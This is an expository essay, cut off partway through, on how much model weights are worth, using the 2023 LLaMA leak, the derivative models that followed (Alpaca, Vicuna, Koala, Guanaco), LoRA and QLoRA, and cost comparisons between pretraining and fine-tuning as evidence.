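# The 2023 LLaMA Leak and Later Open-Weight Models as Evidence on the Value of Model Weights

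## What model weights are and how their value can be judged

Model weights are the numbers that a language model learns during training. Anyone who has them, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model without its developer's help or permission. Most of the leading AI companies keep their best weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Others publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta built LLaMA, a family of language models, in early 2023 and intended its weights for researchers, but they leaked to the public that March. Developers have since deliberately released the weights of far larger models. The model card of *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights, more than forty times as many as the largest LLaMA model had.

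The main public evidence on how much a set of weights is worth, and to whom, is what people and companies did with these files. Interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of what a weight file contains and what its holder would have had without it.

### From training to a file

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and arrives at a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of weights. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions useless. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, repeats one small correction a great many times. The model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, the training software measures the error, and it then shifts every weight slightly in the direction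 that reduces the error. In its simplest form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has not yet learned to follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

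Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training generally takes much less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

Running a finished model doesn't change its weights and mainly requires enough memory to hold them. A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, according to *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Developers reduce this size by quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which works out to about four and a half bits per weight. Quantization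 also lets smaller models run on a single machine. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025 with 117 billion weights, runs on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open weights models since GPT-2*.

### What the file reveals

A weight file is a collection of numerical tables, and their number and dimensions show most of the network's architecture, or layout. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists 80 layers and an internal width of 8,192 numbers for the largest model, both of which anyone with the file could find by counting. The paper also lists a learning rate, a batch size of 4 million tokens and a training text of 1.4 trillion tokens, none of which can be counted from the tables. With one correction to the weights per batch, training took about 350,000 corrections, and the file holds only the weights after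 the last one.

Meta published these settings in its paper, along with the make-up of the training text, which included 67% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 4.5% computer code and 4.5% books. Developers rarely disclose this much. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* gives the exact layers and components of the two gpt-oss models, but describes the training text only as mostly English, with a focus on science and technology, coding and general knowledge. Most releases called "open source" leave out the datasets and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*), and the weights alone are not enough to repeat the training from start to finish.

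Researchers can use a model's weights to recover some information about its missing training data, chiefly the data from later stages of training, partly because those stages can use much less data. The LLaMA training text filled about 4.7 terabytes, while the largest model's weights take about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the weights cannot contain all the text. A fine-tuning set may take less than one gigabyte, which a large model can easily memorise. Morris and colleagues compared a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. They calculated how training on each document in a public collection would change the earlier weights, then selected documents whose combined effect would move those weights towards the later ones. The selected documents were a usable substitute for the original data, which the method did not recover. A small model trained on 1,000 of them classified news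 stories with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the original data.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got closer to the original. They prompted a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Many of the resulting texts nearly matched real post-training examples, and a base model trained on such texts regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance. They could check the match only because they chose models whose developers had published the data. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used the weights of fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, two small, old models, to estimate what share of the training text came from each source, with average errors of about 5 and 10 percentage points. Pretraining text can also be extracted, but only in parts. *Extracting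 memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes reconstructing a heavily memorised book from a later Llama model, starting from a single opening passage.

None of these methods accounts for failed experiments. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that this sum excludes the earlier research and trial runs that showed which ingredients mattered, and cites an analysts' estimate that the company's total hardware spending was well over $500 million. Someone who downloads V3 gets a good model that benefits from those trials, but no record of what DeepSeek tried and dropped.

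### Three uses and the idea of marginal value

Someone who holds a model's weights can use them in three ways. First, they can run the model, including on private data, without paying usage fees or relying on a provider who can refuse a request or withdraw the service. Second, they can train it further to make a derivative model, starting from someone else's completed pretraining instead of from random numbers. Third, they can use it to learn how to build another model, by reading off its architecture, studying how it works inside, or generating text to train the other model on. Training on generated text in this way is called imitation training, or distillation. It does not strictly require the weights, because a developer can collect the outputs of a closed model through paid access.

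So the file may add little even where the model is very useful. The quantity to look for is marginal value, which this account defines as follows:

marginal value = benefit with the weights − benefit with the best available alternative

Both benefits are measured for one particular holder, after subtracting what the holder spends on hardware, staff and time. The alternative may be a paid service, a free model, the holder's own model, or no model at all. Marginal value does not fall below zero, since a holder can always leave the file unused. Writers on AI risk apply the same subtraction to harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the risk they add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search.

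An invented case shows how much the second term matters. An insurer wants a model to draft replies to customers' letters. Its privacy rules forbid sending the letters to an outside service, and no free model is good enough. With a certain weight file, it would save $100,000 a month in labour and spend $20,000 on machines. Because it has no alternative, the file is worth $80,000 a month to it. A software company has just as many letters and would pay the same for machines, but it already owns a model that saves $97,000 a month, so the file is worth only $3,000 a month to it. If a developer later publishes free weights that would save the insurer $90,000 a month at the same running cost, the first file's marginal value to the insurer drops from $80,000 to $10,000 a month, even though the file works as well as before.

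Any estimate of marginal value therefore needs a date. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. That cost tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated the capability, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Free alternatives can also be close to the frontier. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two leading closed models of the time, on many benchmarks. A small gap in scores can still mean a large difference in value, because a model that falls just short of what a task requires is worth nothing for that task.

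### Who can use what

Holders of model weights differ in what they already have and in what they can do with the file. Three groups appear repeatedly in the evidence. Users, including hobbyists, academic groups and small firms with a few owned or rented GPUs, can run a model or fine-tune it lightly. Post-training companies have the staff, data and computing power for long fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but do not pretrain competitive base models. Pretraining developers, such as Meta, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, can make a base model themselves.

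| Holder | Running the model | Training it further | Learning how to build the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Yes, if the model fits their hardware | Light fine-tuning | Very little; they can study a model but not build its successor |
| Post-training companies | Yes, often inside a product | Yes, at scale | In part; lessons about post-training carry over to the next base model they adopt |
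| Pretraining developers | Yes | Yes, at scale | Yes, including architecture and pretraining |

The boundaries between these groups shift with model size. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA ran on a single GPU. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models now take substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune, so a user who could have run that LLaMA at home has to rent machines for Kimi K3 or pay a company that hosts it. Companies also move between the groups. Some start by post-training other developers' models and later pretrain their own.

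### A claim to test

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, compares the value of weights with that of an AI company's other secrets. It argues that weights combine everything that goes into an advanced model, above all computing power, data and improvements in method. An outsider would need all of these to reproduce the weights, but could use a copy with only the computing power to run it and knowledge of the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

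Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND two years later, compare weights with "algorithmic insights", the techniques, methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. They write that weights give "immediate, deployable capability", since the holder can run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it without further research. An insight gives a "generative advantage" because its owner can apply it to successive generations of models, but only if they have enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. They use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that obtained this method before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. They conclude that the value of a stolen insight depends heavily on who receives it, so the threat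 is more varied for insights than for weights.

The argument is plausible but rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and the open-weight record can test it at several points. "Immediate" fits a file that runs on one GPU better than one that needs a cluster and a team to operate it. The conclusion about recipients looks doubtful given the insurer and the software company. The value of weights may vary just as widely as the value of insights, but for a different reason. Insights are more useful to holders who already have a great deal, while weights may be more useful to those who have little. The two kinds of asset also overlap, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grant that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. If RAND's contrast is right, users and post-training companies should have gained quickly from published weights, and pretraining developers should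 have adopted the methods but mostly not used the files.

### Kinds of evidence

The history of the LLaMA leak and later releases shows what people did and when, but not what they would have done otherwise, because nobody can observe a 2023 without the leak.

Experiments come closer to that comparison. A researcher can apply the same fine-tuning to two base models and attribute the difference in results to the weights. But the results are usually benchmark scores, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many common tests are outdated, cover a narrow set of tasks, or consist of questions that were in the models' training data. Many experiments also use small models, and Morris and colleagues used none with more than about 3 billion weights.

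Public usage data, such as counts of downloads and derivative models, cover far more cases, but they measure interest better than use. One download may serve thousands of people or none, and the counts leave out private derivatives. Tse and colleagues also note that decentralised release makes real-world spread and use hard to track.

Reports on individual users and firms sometimes include the alternative that a holder rejected, which is needed for the subtraction. But most come from people who are pleased with the result or have a product to sell, and a company that built on a competitor's weights may prefer not to say so.

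## The LLaMA leak and the three months that followed

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the models but reserved the weights for researchers. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes a non-commercial licence and case-by-case approval for academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories.

That arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to a torrent (a peer-to-peer download) of the whole set, and it spread to other sites within hours or days, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, then made the files much easier to get. In an interview transcript posted as shawwn (2023), he recalls that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the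 files that had already arrived and found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the approved applicant behind the leak. The link still worked, and it downloaded at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told everyone about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had copied everything to a hosting service that doesn't charge for outgoing traffic, and he assumed that thousands of people downloaded the models from there.

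Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. The company also said it would continue its open research practice, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* (2023). Meanwhile, it sent takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove Presser's download script, and GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in the script's network. By then the weights had been circulating for seventeen days, and removing material from GitHub could not delete the copies on people's own machines.

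Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023). They accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and had apparently made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They noted that LLaMA would write a note from a supposed son asking for money, while ChatGPT would not. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used, and why it had not offered access through its own servers. The misuse they could cite after three months was fairly mild. People had used the model to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed a commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

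### What had leaked

LLaMA came in four sizes. The table compares them with the closed models of the time and two open ones, using the scores and training costs that Touvron and colleagues reported. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Could outsiders download it before LLaMA? | MMLU score (%) | Training GPU-hours |
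|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 | – | 35.1 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 | – | 46.9 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 | – | 57.8 | 530,432 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 | – | 63.4 | 1,022,362 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | No | 43.9 | – |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 | No | 67.5 | – |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 | No | 69.3 | – |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | Yes | 33.6 | – |
| OPT | 30 | Yes | 26.1 | – |

The 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many weights. The largest model outscored Chinchilla on all but one of the common-sense tests with scores for both, but trailed Chinchilla and PaLM on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues suspected that this was because they had trained it on too few books and academic papers. They had deliberately trained small models for longer than usual because smaller models cost less to run on servers. That choice also put the models within reach of people who owned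 one graphics card.

Presser remembers an early consensus on Twitter that the model was bad. He traced the poor output to Meta's sample code, which chose words too randomly and had nothing to stop the model repeating itself. After he changed a few settings, the output seemed to him close to GPT-3's. People who had the weights also needed this know-how, and with so many trying the model, somebody supplied it within days.

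### Running it on a laptop

On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, an open-source developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary computer. He wrote in his first notes, which Willison quotes, that it was "hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly. The program relied on 4-bit quantization, which leaves sixteen possible values for each stored number. Quantization software typically divides the weights into small blocks, records one scale factor for each block, and rounds each weight to the nearest of the sixteen levels on that scale. The 7B model shrank from about 13 gigabytes to 4, and the 13B model from about 26 to just under 8.

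Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, reports running the 7B model on his laptop the same night and the 13B model the next morning. On 12 March another developer ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, at about ten seconds per token. The next day a third ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds a 100-token reply takes about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone. The developers offered these demonstrations only as proof that the model would run.

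### Alpaca

The first well-known derivative model appeared on 13 March, ten days after the leak. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford, describes how the group turned the 7B base model into one that follows instructions. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available through paid access, and had it generate 52,000 different instructions with answers, which cost less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these for three hours on eight GPUs, for less than $100. The fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours, compared with the 82,432 Meta had used for pretraining.

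Five of the student authors compared Alpaca with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The authors were surprised, but they warned that the test was small and that Alpaca made up facts more readily than text-davinci-003, such as when it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The near tie is also weak evidence that the two models were equally capable, because the questions were mostly easy, everyday requests such as drafting emails. The team behind Vicuna, a later LLaMA derivative, objected that leading chatbots answered these questions so well that people struggled to see any difference between them.

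The Stanford group published its code and data and asked Meta for guidance about releasing the weights. It soon took down its public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

### Low-rank adaptation

The programmer Eric Wang did not wait for the weights. His project *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), whose first commit also dates from 13 March, reproduced the Alpaca training in under five hours on one consumer graphics card. A week earlier CyberScoop had written that adapting LLaMA to harmful tasks would take "a fair amount of technical skill", but having a working script in circulation greatly reduced the skill needed.

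Wang's shortcut was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had developed at Microsoft almost two years before. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA leaves them all alone and learns a compact correction:

1. Take one table of weights from the model, W, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and freeze it.
2. Add two thin tables, B with *d* rows and *r* columns and A with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* (the "rank") is a small number such as 8. Multiplied together, they make a table of the same shape as W.
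3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
4. Run the training examples through both parts. For an input *x*, the output is W*x* + *s*BA*x*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor.
5. After each batch, adjust only A and B to reduce the error.
6. At the end, either add *s*BA to W, which gives an ordinary model that runs at the usual speed, or keep A and B as a small separate file, called an adapter.

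A square table in LLaMA 7B with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the two thin tables together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Most of the memory saving comes from the training software keeping running statistics only for the weights it adjusts, not for the frozen ones. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

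The method assumes that the change a task requires is simple, even if the model is not. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, though on narrow tasks such as turning questions into database queries or summarising conversations. Teaching a base model to answer like an assistant also seems to require only a simple change, but teaching it a new body of knowledge may require a more complex one.

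### Vicuna, Koala and the trouble with grading chatbots

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published on 30 March, announced a model built by students and professors from five universities. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They raised the maximum text length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 and trained only on the chatbot's side of each conversation. Training took a day on eight GPUs. It cost about $300 instead of the normal price of around $1,000 because the team rented spare machines that the cloud company could reclaim at any moment.

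Vicuna's headline claim was "90% ChatGPT quality", with an asterisk leading to the words "fun and non-scientific". The team wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, then asked GPT-4 to score each pair of answers out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, so Vicuna scored 92% as much. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions and Vicuna's as good or better on the other 45%. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) reproduces a chart based on the same results, in which LLaMA 13B scores 68% without any fine-tuning and a 13B version of Alpaca scores 76%. Reading 92% as nearly all of ChatGPT's ability would therefore mean crediting LLaMA 13B, which only continues text, with two thirds of that ability.

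The Vicuna team later studied GPT-4 as a judge more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agree with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other. This supports using GPT-4 to rank chatbots by which answers people like, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges well where people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The team had acknowledged in the original announcement that GPT-4 judged mathematics and code poorly.

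In those weeks, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, fine-tuned LLaMA on dialogue from the web at Berkeley and asked users to compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's. Users rated Koala's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's in just over half of the cases. In May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal Google memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Its timeline gives a training cost of $100 for GPT4All, another model from those weeks, by the company Nomic, but no test of it. The memo also lists Open Assistant, a volunteer project that on 15 April released a model and the human-written conversations used to train it. Users preferred its answers to ChatGPT's 48.3% of the time. Presser had guessed on 6 March that an open ChatGPT-style model trained on human feedback would take up to two years, but Open Assistant released one less than six weeks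 later.

### QLoRA and Guanaco

LoRA still has to hold the frozen weights in memory, and at 16 bits each, LLaMA 65B's weights do not fit on one of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Meta had trained it on. In May, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits and expanding each block back to 16 bits just before using it. Training passes the error signal back through the expanded weights but updates only the adapters, which stay at 16 bits.

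QLoRA cut the GPU memory needed to fine-tune LLaMA 65B from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on one professional card. Earlier attempts to train on top of quantized weights had failed. Trained weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, so QLoRA places its sixteen quantization levels closer together near zero, where most of the weights are. It also quantizes the scale factors, which saves another 3 gigabytes on the 65B model, and moves data to the computer's main memory when the GPU briefly runs out of its own. QLoRA needed adapters on every layer's tables of weights, because the usual practice of adapting only some of them fell short of full fine-tuning.

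The University of Washington group used QLoRA to train more than a thousand models. The best, called Guanaco, were trained on about 9,000 conversations from the Open Assistant project. The 65B version took 24 hours to train on one GPU, and the 33B version took less than 12 hours on a consumer card. GPT-4 scored Guanaco 65B at 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, plus or minus 4.4 percentage points.

The same paper gives good reasons to doubt that figure. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, and Vicuna scored 91% or 99% of ChatGPT's total depending on the order. On individual questions, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of human raters was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human ratings were hardly more convincing. They placed the smallest Guanaco, with 7 billion weights, third out of eight, ahead of the 33B version and well ahead of ChatGPT, which came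 seventh. On a larger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 placed ChatGPT slightly above the best Guanaco. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that existing chatbot benchmarks could not be trusted to measure how good these models were. Guanaco 65B scored 62.2% on MMLU, a little below the unmodified base model's 63.4%.

| Project | Released (days after the leak) | LLaMA size | Fine-tuning data | Reported cost or time | Support for its quality |
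|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 March (7) | 7B and 13B | None | An evening of programming | None; it ran |
| Alpaca | 13 March (10) | 7B | 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model | Under $600 | Blind comparison by five authors |
| Alpaca-LoRA | 13 March (10) | 7B at first | Alpaca's | Under 5 hours on one card | Informal impressions |
| GPT4All | 25 March (22) | Not in the memo | Not in the memo | $100 | None in the memo |
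| Vicuna | 30 March (27) | 13B | 70,000 ChatGPT conversations | $300 | GPT-4 on 80 questions |
| Koala | 3 April (31) | 13B | Dialogue from the web | $100 | User study |
| Open Assistant | 15 April (43) | 33B | Volunteers' conversations | Not in the memo | User preferences |
| Guanaco | May (under 90) | 7B to 65B | 9,000 of the same conversations | 24 hours on one GPU for 65B | GPT-4 and human raters |

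### How much of this needed the leak

An authorised release alone could plausibly have produced Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco. All four came from universities, which Meta's rules expressly covered. Neither Taori and colleagues at Stanford nor LMSYS explains how they obtained their copies of LLaMA, but the Stanford group thanked Meta for releasing the models and wrote to the company for guidance, which they would have been unlikely to do with an illicit copy. Alpaca came out seventeen days after Meta's announcement, and its training took an afternoon.

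Without the leak, the models built on LLaMA could not have reached the same audience. The model card of *Koala* offers only a "weights diff", a list of numbers that a user has to add to Meta's original weights, because the licence did not let Berkeley pass on the originals. The diff is useless to anyone without LLaMA. A volunteer known as TheBloke then did the addition and published the complete model as *koala-13B-HF*. Adapters also need the base weights, so they could circulate freely only because those weights already did. On the day Alpaca appeared, Wang changed the script that runs Alpaca-LoRA in a commit labelled "decapoda". The instructions for a fork of *Alpaca-LoRA* load the base model from "decapoda-research", a copy uploaded by a third party rather than by Meta.

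The laptop experiments depended on the leak most of all. llama.cpp contains no weights, and Gerganov could have written it with an approved copy, had Meta given him one. But the people who tried the program, reported faults and moved it to phones were hobbyists and independent programmers, whom Meta's list of eligible applicants did not include. The leak seems to have affected who could use a model and improve the tools around it more than who could make a new one. This judgement is tentative, because the leak came only a week after the authorised release, too soon to show what approved researchers would have done alone, and because researchers and volunteers soon used each other's work. Alpaca-LoRA used an academic group's training data and memory-saving software, and Guanaco used volunteers' conversations.

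Companies could lawfully gain the least from the leak because the licence barred commercial use. They could learn from LLaMA but not sell anything built on it. Willison therefore expected LLaMA to end up as a demonstration rather than a base that people kept using, and other groups were soon pretraining freely licensed replacements such as RedPajama and OpenLLaMA.

### Why earlier open models had not done the same

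People could download large language models before LLaMA. GPT-NeoX, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, had 20 billion weights. Meta's own OPT came in many sizes, and the largest version of BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, was about as big as GPT-3. Willison counted dozens of open models from the preceding years but found none that was at once small enough to run on his own hardware, good enough to be useful, and open enough to tinker with.

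The scores support his view. LLaMA 7B did better on MMLU than GPT-NeoX with a third of the weights, and OPT 30B was barely above guessing. The largest versions of OPT and BLOOM were too big for an ordinary laptop, however well the software was written. A model with 175 billion weights takes 350 gigabytes at 16 bits and nearly 90 even at 4 bits. Touvron and colleagues list 809,472 GPU-hours for training the largest OPT and 1,082,880 for the largest BLOOM, and the BLOOM figure is higher than that of any single LLaMA model. LLaMA 13B took about an eighth of BLOOM's computing and was far more useful to somebody with one graphics card. The amount of computing used to train a model is therefore a poor guide to how much outsiders will gain from its weights.

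Timing may partly explain why LLaMA drew more projects than these three models did. ChatGPT came out after them, at the end of November 2022, and created both the demand for a private chatbot and cheap material for training one. Alpaca's data came from an OpenAI model and Vicuna's from ChatGPT, and developers used GPT-4 for much of the grading. Had LLaMA leaked a year earlier, the wave would probably have been smaller. But timing doesn't explain why projects chose LLaMA as their base model. From 13 March anyone could have fine-tuned OPT or BLOOM on Alpaca's public data without touching leaked files. Some teams did use other bases, including Open Assistant, which fine-tuned an open model called Pythia on its own data. Yet the projects that drew attention kept choosing LLaMA despite its licence, and the obvious reason is that it was better for its size.

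### "We Have No Moat"

The Google memo drew the boldest conclusion from these events. An anonymous person had shared it on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad verified its origin and published it on 4 May in their newsletter, SemiAnalysis. They stressed that it was one researcher's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

The memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over rivals. It said outsiders with $100 and a model of 13 billion weights were managing tasks that Google found hard with $10 million and 540 billion weights. It credited this to LoRA, because LoRA updates are cheap and can be stacked, so one person can add instruction-following, another dialogue, and a third reasoning. The memo expected these additions to outweigh a larger model's head start over time, and a company that trained a new large model from scratch would lose them all. It also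 argued that customers would not pay for restricted models once free ones were about as good, and that Meta had come out ahead because outsiders were now improving its architecture without pay. The memo advised Google to publish the weights of its smaller models and predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed course.

Some of the evidence was weak even then. The memo calls the best open models "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", though its own timeline describes Vicuna's evaluation method as suspect. It also dates Vicuna to 19 March, eleven days before the team announced it, which puts it a week after Alpaca instead of seventeen days.

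Three and a half years later, the prediction about small models looks plainly wrong. Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed models, has trillions of weights, and a company pretrained it at great expense rather than assembling it from $100 adapters. As the LoRA formula shows, an adapter corrects one particular table W, so it is generally of no use to a new model with different weights. The memo's author wrongly took this as an argument against retraining. Abandoning an adapter that cost $100 to make loses only about $100, and a better base model is easily worth that.

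The memo was more accurate about customisation. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing number of good adapters on public sites, for both image and language models. The memo was also right that the quality gap between open and closed models would narrow, but wrong about who would narrow it. Well-funded developers who chose to publish their weights did so, and Moonshot AI overtook Meta despite Meta's early lead among hobbyists. OpenAI did partly change course by releasing the gpt-oss models in 2025, but it kept the weights of its strongest models private.

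The commercial forecast failed as stated, because leading companies still sell access to models whose weights they keep. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group, anticipated this in a reply the day after the memo appeared. The group agreed that large companies' technical advantages were shrinking but expected their business and resource advantages to last. The writer used ChatGPT regularly but knew few people who had switched to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, even though Bing had its own chatbot.

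## Experiments that separate the base weights from the fine-tuning

Developers who built on LLaMA in spring 2023 spent a few hundred dollars per model because Meta had already paid for the pretraining. Pretraining the 7B model took about 3,400 times as many GPU-hours as Taori and colleagues used to fine-tune it into Alpaca on the same type of GPU. For the 65B model and Guanaco, the ratio is roughly 43,000 to 1, if the cards were comparable.

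Alpaca's computing cost less than $100, or under $4.17 per GPU-hour. The table uses an assumed rate of $4, along with the GPU-hours and energy estimate that Touvron and colleagues gave for LLaMA.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $4 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Alpaca 7B | 24 | $96 |
| Pretraining LLaMA 7B | 82,432 | $330,000 |
| Pretraining LLaMA 65B | 1,022,362 | $4.1 million |
| Final runs for all four LLaMA sizes | 1,770,394 | $7.1 million |
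| Whole LLaMA project, from its energy use | about 6.0 million | about $24 million |

Including the training examples, which cost just under $500, brings Alpaca's total cost to almost $600 and lowers the ratio of the 7B model's pretraining cost to Alpaca's from 3,400 to about 550. The examples were cheap only because an OpenAI model wrote them, so Alpaca benefited from OpenAI's pretraining as well as Meta's.

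The last row of the table comes from a section on carbon emissions in Meta's paper. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the project used 2,638 megawatt-hours, assuming that each GPU draws 400 watts and adding 10% for the data centre's overhead. Dividing the energy by 0.44 kilowatts gives about 6.0 million GPU-hours. (They also write that they used 2,048 GPUs for about five months, which would be 7.4 million GPU-hours if every GPU had run continuously.) The four final runs account for only 30% of the 6.0 million. The rest probably went to trial runs and failed runs, though the paper does not itemise it. The paper does mention exploratory experiments in which a second, differently filtered version of the Common Crawl text improved the model.

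Anyone who downloaded LLaMA avoided all of this work. But a developer with its own cluster could have used the paper to skip much of the search for good settings, and repeated only the run for the size it wanted. The 65B file would have saved such a developer perhaps 1 million GPU-hours, not 6 million. The saving is larger when the original developer keeps its training recipe secret, because without the weights the recipient would also have to do the search.

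### Instruction tuning on several bases

These ratios measure what a recipient saves, not how much of a model's ability comes from its base weights. In principle, a cheap fine-tuning run could account for most of a model's usefulness.

Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on instructions, using a protocol Google had developed for its own models, and its MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. They also list scores for other models, which allow a before-and-after comparison for four base models.

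| Base model | MMLU before instruction tuning (%) | MMLU after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 26.1 | 43.2 | 17.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 55.1 | 59.6 | 4.5 |
| PaLM 62B, pretrained for longer | 62.8 | 66.1 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.4 | 68.9 | 5.5 |

The two PaLM rows give the cleanest comparison because the models have the same size and developer. Extra pretraining added 7.7 points and instruction tuning added 4.5. OPT gained far more from tuning than the others, but it started barely above guessing. Even after tuning, it scored below the 46.9% of an unmodified LLaMA 13B, which has less than half as many weights. A different team tuned OPT on different data, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

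The kind of fine-tuning matters too. Guanaco's training on chat conversations slightly lowered LLaMA's MMLU score, while Meta's instruction tuning raised it by more than five points. Training on instructions with definite answers probably also teaches a model how to answer exam questions.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, systematically varied the base model and the fine-tuning data. The Berkeley group included everyone who had made Koala, which users had rated about level with ChatGPT, so they were partly checking their own earlier result. They fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of this output came from about 50,000 conversations on ShareGPT, and the rest came from a published collection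 of ChatGPT answers and from chatbots on Discord.

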